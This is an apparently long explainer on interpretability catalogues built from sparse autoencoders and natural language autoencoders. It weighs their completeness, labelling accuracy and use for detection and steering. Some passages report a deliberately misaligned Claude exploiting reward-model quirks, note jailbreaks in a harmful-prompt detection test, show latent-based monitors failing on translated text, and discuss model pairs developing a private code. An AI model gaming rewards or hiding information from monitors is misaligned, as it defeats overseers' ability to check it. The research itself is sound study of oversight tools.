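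A stable dictionary provably does not guarantee that the same latents activate on the same input. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. Two catalogues could then contain the same directions but attach different passages, and so different labels, to them.

They also prove that an SAE is nearly identifiable under four conditions. It must reconstruct the activations with little error. The directions active on any two inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Latents must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their strengths must vary enough within each combination. The condition on directions resembles the one in the atomic theory, but it applies only to combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it for a trained SAE.

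To meet the conditions, Nelson and colleagues let latents take negative values, added a penalty for directions that overlap too much, and replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. On artificial data with 4,096 known directions, the dictionaries from two runs of an ordinary TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.61. With all three changes, the average was 0.999.

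The changes worked less well on real activations from Pythia 160M. With 40 latents active at a time, two runs of the TopK SAE agreed on about 23 of them. Allowing negative values, without the other two changes, raised this to about 31. With all three changes, two runs agreed on only about 22, although this version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

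Even a fully identifiable SAE might not find the network's own features. A team can make any SAE reproducible by fixing its seed and data, but consistent results can still be wrong. Identifiability rules out one kind of error, and current SAEs for language models don't yet have it.

### Dead latents and missing concepts

Most releases are advertised by the number of latents they contain, but some latents never fire. Researchers call these dead and usually identify them by running millions of tokens through the model. Anthropic reported in 2024 that about 2 per cent of the latents were dead in its 1-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 35 per cent in the 4-million one, and 65 per cent in the 34-million one. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million working entries. Amodei suggests that even a small model may have a billion concepts. If so, the working entries would cover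 about 1 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent if all 34 million worked.

Dead latents are partly a training problem. OpenAI added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss, and reported that only 7 per cent of the 16 million latents in its GPT-4 dictionary were dead. But a revived latent may not represent anything useful, so a low share of dead latents doesn't show that the dictionary is nearly complete.

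One direct test of how much a dictionary leaves out is to look for entries for things the model can name. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in its dictionary of 34 million. The boroughs are well known, and the recovery principle suggests that the dictionary would miss more of the rarer concepts, since it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms. A team pursuing enumerative safety could train the SAE on more text about rare, dangerous concepts, but it would have to know which ones to worry about.

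### What the reconstructions miss

Researchers can also estimate how much a dictionary leaves out, without naming the missing concepts, by measuring how much of the activations it fails to reconstruct. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, a 128-fold increase in size, from 768 to 98,304 latents, reduced the average squared error by about 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14.

The gains also shrank, from an 18 per cent cut in the error at the first doubling to 6 per cent at the last. If each further doubling also cut it by 6 per cent, halving the remaining error would take about 12 more doublings, or 400 million latents for one layer of a small model from 2019. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because all these dictionaries were trained on the same 300 million tokens and the larger ones may have needed more. Allowing more active latents would also reduce the error, but it would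 make the description of each activation longer.

Developers often report a more flattering figure, the share of the model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. For the largest GPT-2 dictionary it is 98 per cent. But the scale starts from the model's performance with the whole layer's activation set to zero, which ruins its predictions. OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 also scored about 98 per cent, yet OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing 2 per cent can therefore include much of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one.

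In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activation, so the error is not just random noise. They also found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages as small ones. Enlarging a dictionary may therefore keep improving the reconstruction of passages it already handles well but leave the difficult ones poorly reconstructed.

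### Features that are not single directions

A list of directions will also be incomplete if some features aren't single directions. Engels and colleagues, cited by Leask and colleagues, found that a group of GPT-2 latents places the days of the week around a circle. The position on the circle represents the day, and specifying it takes two numbers.

An SAE can only approximate such a feature with separate directions. Suppose a network represents the time of day as an angle on a circle, and the SAE uses one latent at a time. With 12 evenly spaced latents, a time halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from the nearest, which leaves an error of sin² 15°, or about 7 per cent of the squared length. With 24 latents, the largest error falls to about 2 per cent. Each larger dictionary adds latents with sensible labels, such as "mid-afternoon", but the network still has only one feature. Counting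 latents would therefore overestimate the number of features, and a larger dictionary could always add more.

Peng and colleagues think circles and other curved shapes are compatible with atoms. They show that small sets of latents in their dictionaries can reproduce such shapes for dates and colours, simply because neighbouring latents tend to be active together. If they are right, a dictionary could contain everything needed to rebuild a circle, but users would also have to know which latents belong together, and a catalogue that labels each latent separately doesn't include that information.

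## Whether automated labels are correct

Most people who consult a catalogue rely on its labels because they can't interpret a direction made of thousands of numbers. But a label can be wrong even if its latent reappears in every training run. A wrong label can badly mislead an inspector who searches the catalogue for "deception" and trusts the results, though it does little harm to a theorist who studies only directions and firing rates. Anyone can test a label on new text, and researchers have built automated tests for this.

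### How the pipeline writes a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open pipeline from EleutherAI that has labelled several of the dictionaries on Neuronpedia. The pipeline first runs text through the model and records where each latent fires. The researchers used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256. An average of 15 per cent of the latents in the 131,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B never fired on this sample, so the pipeline had nothing to label them from. Only 1 per cent never fired on text closer to the dictionaries' training data.

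The pipeline then picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent. It can take the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly, or sort all the firing excerpts by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and draw from each. The strongest excerpts can produce a label that is too narrow, such as "French legal text" for a latent that also fires weakly on other French text. A sample from all ten groups would suggest "French text", but if the weak excerpts are very mixed, such a sample can produce a label so broad that it explains little.

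Next, a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads the excerpts, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a label. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than Llama's, and both were similar to labels written by a person. This suggests that the choice of excerpts limits the quality of the labels at least as much as the model's skill does. For example, with only 32 tokens per excerpt, the model is likely to miss any property that shows only over several pages.

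### How another model scores the label

OpenAI researchers led by Steven Bills introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to score labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. A language model reads the label and a passage, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. If the real values on four tokens are 0, 0, 1 and 2 and the model predicts 0, 0, 5 and 10, the score is a perfect 1, because the two sets rise in proportion. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or roughly 0.3 per cent, had labels that scored at least 0.8.

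Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually apply it to a few passages, most of which they choose because the latent fires strongly on them. This barely tests whether the label also fits passages on which the latent doesn't fire. EleutherAI's researchers therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate passages on which the latent fires from the rest, and they propose ways to test this with less compute.

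In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which ones should make the latent fire. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, but worse on detection if the test includes other sentences with "stop". Two other tests don't question a model directly. Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers to measure how similar the label is to each passage. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label helps a model predict the words of a passage.

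All of these tests concern when a latent fires. Intervention scoring concerns what it does. The researchers amplify a latent while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the label becomes to a scoring model that reads the result:

S = average of [log p(label | text written with the latent amplified) − log p(label | text written normally)]

If the label has a probability of 0.01 after normal text and 0.08 after the altered text, the difference in log probability is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The researchers compare interventions of equal strength, since a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, and that output is easy to describe.

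To check the scores, people rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and each score, where 1 means that both give the same order. The costs are for Llama 70B, except for embedding.

| Method | What the score measures | Cost per million latents | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicted strength on each token | $36,000 to $187,000 | 0.60 |
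| Fuzzing | whether the label picks out the right tokens | $6,760 | 0.69 |
| Detection | whether the label picks out the right passages | $5,880 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | how much the label helps to predict the passage | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | similarity of label and passage | $500 | 0.32 |

Writing labels costs much less than scoring them. EleutherAI's researchers put the cost at $200 per million labels. This looks low, because the excerpts alone come to 1.28 billion tokens, which would cost about $440 at the price implied by their scoring costs. On these two estimates, labels for the roughly 120 million latents in Gemma Scope 2's largest SAEs would cost between $24,000 and $53,000, while scoring them by detection would cost about $700,000. This difference in cost is probably one reason so many published labels have no score.

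### What a score of 0.9 can hide

EleutherAI's tests use 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it doesn't. Suppose a label fits 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. It therefore classifies 180 of the 200 passages correctly and scores 0.9.

Now suppose that the latent fires on one passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, it fires on 100, and the label fits 90 of these. The label also fits 9,990 of the 99,900 passages on which the latent doesn't fire. The probability that the latent fires on a passage that fits the label is therefore only

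90 / (90 + 9,990) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Many latents fire even more rarely. EleutherAI's researchers estimate that each latent fires on less than 0.01 per cent of passages, and at that rate the probability falls below 0.1 per cent.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who sees the latent fire and looks up its label gets a description that fits the passage nine times out of ten. But someone who sees the label "questions about poisons" and expects the latent to fire whenever a user asks about a poison will be wrong more than 99 times out of 100. A monitoring system that relied on the latent to detect these questions would miss almost all of them.

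A small test can't identify the labels that avoid this problem. A label that wrongly fits only 1 per cent of non-firing passages has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a test of 100 such passages without a mistake, even though the latent would fire on only about 8 per cent of the ordinary passages that fit the label. Testing thousands of non-firing passages, or choosing harder ones, would give a better estimate. When the pipeline's developers took the non-firing passages from the ten most similar latents, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to roughly chance. They didn't remove passages on which both latents fire, so the labels may be somewhat better than this result suggests.

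### Tests of what the scores show

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's best-scoring neuron labels in 2023 by reading each one as a strict claim, that the neuron fires on all texts about the concept and on no others. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P (how often a predicted case is real) and recall R (how many real cases the prediction catches):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For 300 of these labels, the average F1 was about 0.56, although GPT-4 had rated them highly accurate. F1 is a much harsher measure than a balanced test when a feature rarely fires. The label in the example above scores 0.9 on a balanced test but has an F1 of only 0.018 on ordinary text.

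Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons have the causal effects their labels imply. If a neuron represents a concept, replacing its value in one sentence with its value from another should change the model's output as if the concept had changed. They found little or no effect. This is strong evidence against reading the labels as causal claims, but weaker evidence that the labels are inaccurate, because a network may spread a concept over many neurons. Changing one of them would then do little even if its label were accurate. SAE latents might therefore do better on this test.

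In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on these models and used EleutherAI's pipeline to label and score the latents. The scores were similar to those for the original, trained models.

The labels for a random network can still be correct. Even random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" will score very well. Heap and colleagues also found that latents in the later layers of trained networks tend to fire on more varied tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. A high average score therefore shows that the latents follow simple patterns in the text. To show that the network has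 learned those patterns, a catalogue's makers would have to compare its scores with those for a copy of the network with random weights.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study, randomised the SAE instead of the network. Its baselines kept part of each SAE at or near random values while the rest learned as usual. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. This is less damaging than it looks, because the part that still learns can make a latent fire on a sensible group of passages. But it does mean that a good label is no evidence that the latent's direction has any meaning in the network. In an experiment with artificial data, SAEs reconstructed 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features.

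In EleutherAI's experiments on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents from a trained SAE got higher intervention scores than latents from an untrained one, and labels written for the right latent scored higher than labels assigned at random. Both SAEs were applied to a trained network, so the comparison doesn't answer Heap and colleagues' question, but it suggests that tests of a latent's effects can detect differences that the less compute-intensive scores miss.

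### Labels based on a latent's effects

Some latents are hard to describe by the passages on which they fire but easy to describe by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI's researchers found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. Its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection, where random guessing would score 0.5. The passages on which it fires have little in common except that a word about reputation is likely to come next, and to notice this, the labelling model would have to predict the same kind of word as Gemma. Among the latents the researchers tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores.

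In the same year, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two ways to label latents by their effects on the model's output, both of which need little compute. One multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, and gives the labelling model the tokens with the highest values. The other amplifies the latent and lists the tokens whose probability rises most. These labels predicted the results of steering better than ordinary labels, which are based on the text that activates a latent. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence were best at predicting both when a latent fires and what effects it has. The team also used the method to help find text that activates some latents that had seemed never to fire.

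A catalogue could therefore give every latent separate labels for when it fires and what it does. Both labels may be correct even if they differ. For example, a latent might fire on insults and make the model more polite, so a single label such as "rudeness" would mislead anyone who wanted to amplify the latent to make the model ruder. Labels based on effects also have limits. A latent in an early layer may influence the output only through many later steps, so the tokens it promotes directly may reveal little about what it does.

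### Checking latents against a genome

The usual pipeline doesn't work for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, because neither a language model nor a biologist can see what 40 short stretches of DNA have in common. The researchers instead started from concepts that biologists had already marked on genomes. To find latents for protein-coding DNA, for example, they could take a stretch of about 100,000 letters, compute each latent's average activity inside and outside the coding regions, and keep the ten or so latents with the largest difference.

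*Interpreting Evo 2*, a 2025 account by Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, reports latents for coding sequences, common shapes in folded proteins, several types of RNA and DNA that came from viruses. The researchers used a version of F1 to measure how well latents matched existing annotations, but the account gives examples instead of scores. In one example, latents for protein shapes line up with the predicted structure of a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. The model was trained only on DNA, so it must have learned patterns that relate to how the protein folds.

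Matching latents to genome annotations gives better evidence than a score from a language model, because the biologists who made the annotations knew nothing about the latents, and F1 penalizes every false match. But the method can find only concepts that somebody has annotated, and the annotations contain errors. Researchers also have to confirm the result on DNA they didn't use in the search, since the best of tens of thousands of latents may match a concept partly by chance.

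Makers of catalogues for language models could do something similar with text that people have already classified. For instance, the European Union publishes its laws in 24 languages, so a team could test whether a latent labelled "French legal text" fires on the French versions but not on the German versions or on recipes written in French.

### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method describes an activation directly, without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of English. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from this text alone. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖², as for an SAE, but the bottleneck is a text of up to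 about 500 tokens instead of a short list of active latents.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text before each activation. They ask Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking at that point, and admit that this prompt "leads the witness". A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's style close to these summaries. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations at the start and 60 to 80 per cent after training.

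The descriptions have led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found them. It is hard to think of a catalogue search that would have suggested looking for such examples.

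However, many of the statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, found that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's statements about a text's theme were right, but only 28 per cent of those about named things and 24 per cent of those about details. For example, the description of a passage on Korean historical records might name a source the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to trust a statement more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Users can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about what the model believes.

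### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because success shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. A postcode likewise picks out a street without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Slava Chalnev that supports this distinction. His descriptions were specific enough to select the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the descriptions did.

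The independent robustness test supports the objection more directly. The researchers trained two autoencoders for a model with 7 billion parameters, one in the normal way and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the normal one accounted for 70 per cent of the variation and the other for 68 per cent, but Claude judged 99.3 per cent of the second one's statements implausible. The normal one also did poorly, and its share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training.

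This result is less alarming because the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word alone may carry much of the information needed for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each summary about the last word reconstructed 67 per cent of the variation. The model was also small, and Anthropic's verbalizer for Opus 4.6 made far more true statements, although it reconstructed less of the variation, about 61 per cent. But this comparison also shows that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a summary is true.

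The verbalizer and the reconstructor might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by shuffling and paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was not in the exact wording. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models trained together on artificial data consistently came to depend on false statements. Such a code could survive translation. For example, if the verbalizer always mentions a certain king when a text is about taxes, the reconstructor can learn to read "king" as "taxes", and a French translation would still mention the king.

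Interventions also provide some evidence about whether a label is correct. When asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 gave an even one if its instructions showed a reward for even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd numbers became more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have just reacted to the added information, as it would to an instruction saying even numbers were penalised. The experiment shows that changing the model's state affects its choice, but not whether the original description of that state as a belief about rewards was correct.

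In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and, in a short final stage of training, rewarded statements that a judge could confirm. This substantially reduced false statements. Applying the reward throughout training instead made the descriptions vague. They also tested whether descriptions reveal things that Qwen3-8B can't easily report, such as a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

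This is encouraging, although the verbalizer may have worked out some of the answers itself instead of finding them in the activation. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen from the text alone. With more training, all scores rose at first, but those for mathematics and historical period later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that such methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

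### Labels written from a latent's direction

Verbalizers can also label latents. Lin and Chanin gave SAE directions to a natural language autoencoder not trained for this and got reasonable labels for some of them. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. When they used the reconstructor to turn existing labels into activations, those activations were almost never close to the latents' directions.

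Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to explain latents. They add a latent's direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model partway through its layers, ask the model for an explanation, and adjust the later layers until the answer matches the label on Neuronpedia. The trained model can label latents it was not trained on, without being given any passages.

The best version uses the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 48,000 training labels. A judge compared its labels with Neuronpedia's on three sets of latents. The labels agreed for 52.3 per cent of latents that met the standard for training data, 56.1 per cent of those that met a stricter standard, and 80.5 per cent of a set of low-numbered latents, which this type of SAE trains to be useful even without the others. Without training, the same model produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's in at most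 2.5 per cent of cases. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, in some cases below 10 per cent.

These figures measure how closely the trained model imitates Neuronpedia's labels, which Meng and colleagues point out are also guesses based on passages. They used a language model to select the more reliable labels for both training and testing, so the success rate for a whole dictionary is unknown. Measuring agreement also can't show when the new label is better. For example, one latent always fires most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever". To show that such cases are typical, the team would have to test both labels on new passages and by intervention.

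One result suggests that the model does more than look up stored phrases. When Meng and colleagues added a direction for exhaustion to one for deadlines, the model produced "deadlines and exhaustion", and directions for love and coffee gave "love of coffee". Without further training, the model's labels also agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56 to 66 per cent of latents in a smaller dictionary for the same layer. The method is therefore useful for labelling new dictionaries, whose entries will partly differ from those in old ones.

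### Whether a fixed catalogue is still needed

If a model can describe any activation on request, researchers might not need millions of stored labels. Such descriptions also aren't limited to concepts that have a latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude behaved oddly. The model had learned from invented research papers that certain habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, get high scores from the models used in training, and it was exploiting this. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the cause without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

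A tool that writes descriptions on demand may also stay usable for longer than a catalogue, which describes one version of a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took autoencoders made for the original models and reused them on lightly retrained versions. The reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

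The main disadvantage is the amount of computation required. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to describe in full. An SAE can process every token with a few matrix multiplications, and looking up the labels of the active latents takes almost no further computation. Training an autoencoder is also computationally intensive. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

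Researchers can also search a catalogue for concepts that the model might represent, whereas a verbalizer describes only the activations it is given. Enumerative safety requires a list, even if no existing list is complete. Two teams that dispute a latent's label can run the same experiment on the same direction, such as switching the latent off. A verbalizer may describe the same activation differently each time, and researchers cannot switch off its description to test it.

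Researchers have so far kept building catalogues alongside the new tools. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. If methods like SAEVerbalizer become reliable, the stored labels may be the most dispensable part of a catalogue, because researchers could keep the directions and firing records and generate labels when needed.

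## Whether the catalogues help to predict and control models

A catalogue with gaps and some wrong labels could still be worth having if it lets people do some things better than they could without it. Anyone who thinks data can replace theory has to accept this test.

People have tried to use feature dictionaries for three tasks. Detection means watching a model's activity for a property chosen in advance, such as a user's intention to cause harm. Steering means changing what a model writes by strengthening or suppressing a latent. Discovery means finding something nobody was looking for. Each task has other methods that need no dictionary, and the results of a comparison depend heavily on how good an alternative the researchers chose.

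### Detecting a known property

The main alternative to SAEs for detection is the linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared probes with SAEs on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wants to do harm. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because, for example, they asked the model to count the words in a harmful request. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training examples.

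The team expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they scored distinctly lower than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

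Part of the problem is that the dictionary loses information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructions from Gemma Scope's SAE scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations. It would put about 49 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one for the original probe. On familiar prompts it scored only 0.002 lower, so a developer who tested only those would hardly have noticed the difference.

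The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because examining their latents led the team to improve the data, which helped the linear probe as well. One of the most useful latents fired on question marks, which distinguished the datasets because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences. Harmful intent may also be too vague a concept to match a few latents, although Smith and colleagues point out that a linear probe would then be unlikely to generalise so well.

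Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression (a type of linear probe) and a small neural network, and used the one that did best on a validation set for the test set. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. These probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. With plenty of training data, SAE probes did best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the options slightly lowered average test performance.

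An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. If SAEs help with detection at all, they should help when the training data are too poor for an ordinary probe to find the right direction. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried training sets with as few as two examples, with very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes still brought no improvement on average. On eight tasks the researchers changed the kind of text after training, for instance by translating it, and logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe.

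One of these failures involved a latent that seemed ideal for recognising the phrase "living room". It was labelled "mentions of living rooms" and had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. On French translations its AUC was only 0.64, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. A monitor built on this latent would fail when a user switched to French, and its makers could not have predicted this from the label.

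Anthropic's researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset, using probes that take each latent's highest value anywhere in the passage. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But their ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added one that learns which tokens in the passage to use, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7 per cent.

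Many SAE probes were almost as good at detection as the alternatives, but the results give someone with labelled examples little reason to train a dictionary first.

### Steering a model

A catalogue might be more useful to someone who has no examples and looks up a concept by its label. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this for both detection and steering. They took concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, 500 for each of four layers (two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B). A language model wrote examples with and without each concept, and the other methods learned from 144 of these per concept.

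The simplest of those methods is the difference in means:

w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Steering adds a multiple of w to the model's activations while it writes. Steering with an SAE does the same with the direction of the latent labelled with the concept. Wu and colleagues also tried two methods that don't edit the activations directly. In one, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to mention the concept. The other was LoRA, which adds a small number of weights to the model and trains only those.

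A language model judged each steered reply on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. Each gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A reply with a zero on any question gets zero overall, as when a model asked for a pasta recipe writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge instead. The table gives averages over the four layers.

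| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

A reply with no zero on any of the three questions scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five out of six replies steered by SAE latents failed completely on one of them. Prompting scored better for about 94 per cent of the concepts.

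Much of the poor detection performance comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the label and used the examples to pick the best latent in the dictionary, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries usually had a suitable latent, but the catalogue's labels led to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even 0.917 is barely above the AUC of a classifier that only counts words, and anyone who has the examples could use the difference in means instead.

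Choosing the latent by example did not help with steering. One explanation is that the inputs that make a latent fire don't necessarily indicate how it affects the output. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues reported that leaving out latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as good.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each latent fired in each post and matched the latent to the tag that best fit this pattern. After discarding rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A hundred random latents with their Neuronpedia labels steered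 it about as badly as before.

This shows that some latents steer well and that AxBench underestimated them, but not that a typical latent steers well, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected a few dozen out of 131,000. They also used different concepts from AxBench, and prompting scored better on these too. On the concept question alone, SAEs scored almost as well as prompting, so most of the difference comes from the harm steering does to the rest of the reply. Jørgensen and Hansen call the method "an exercise in *controlled damage*" and don't recommend it for products.

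SAE steering has so far controlled models less well than prompting, which is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Prompting can't replace steering in research, however. Researchers can test what a particular latent does by strengthening it, but they learn nothing about that latent when a model writes about baseball on request.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

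In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from detection and steering, where the user already knows the concept and many other methods work well. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, because few other methods can produce a long list of precise candidates.

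Their main example comes from their own research on why some news headlines attract more readers than others. They trained an SAE on an embedding model's output for each headline, picked the latents that best predicted the number of readers, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

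Discovery also tolerates errors better than detection does. A detector that is right only a quarter of the time is of little use, but a search for hypotheses can still be useful at that rate. If a search yields 20 hypotheses and only five are right, testing all 20 on new headlines wastes some effort but leaves roughly five findings.

The distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known, and with only a handful of positive cases. The headline study also shows only that an SAE is a good instrument for analysing text, in this case headlines. It does not show that a catalogue helps people understand the model it describes. Smith and colleagues likewise found in their own work that SAEs had mostly helped them investigate datasets.

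Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether researchers could also make such discoveries with ordinary methods. One latent in a dictionary of a million seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, but it also fired on many sentences labelled "grammatical" in a well-known collection of grammar examples. Most of these turned out to be ungrammatical, and a vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of a sample of 1,000 labels were wrong. Another latent showed that in a set of human and AI-written texts, the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later used logistic regression to find both problems, by examining the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels and the tokens to which it responded most.

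By then, they already knew what to look for. Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, say in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that the work was considerably easier with SAEs and a site like Neuronpedia. They also doubt that logistic regression would work if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important one. A linear probe combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while a dictionary lists each feature separately.

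### Hidden objectives and system cards

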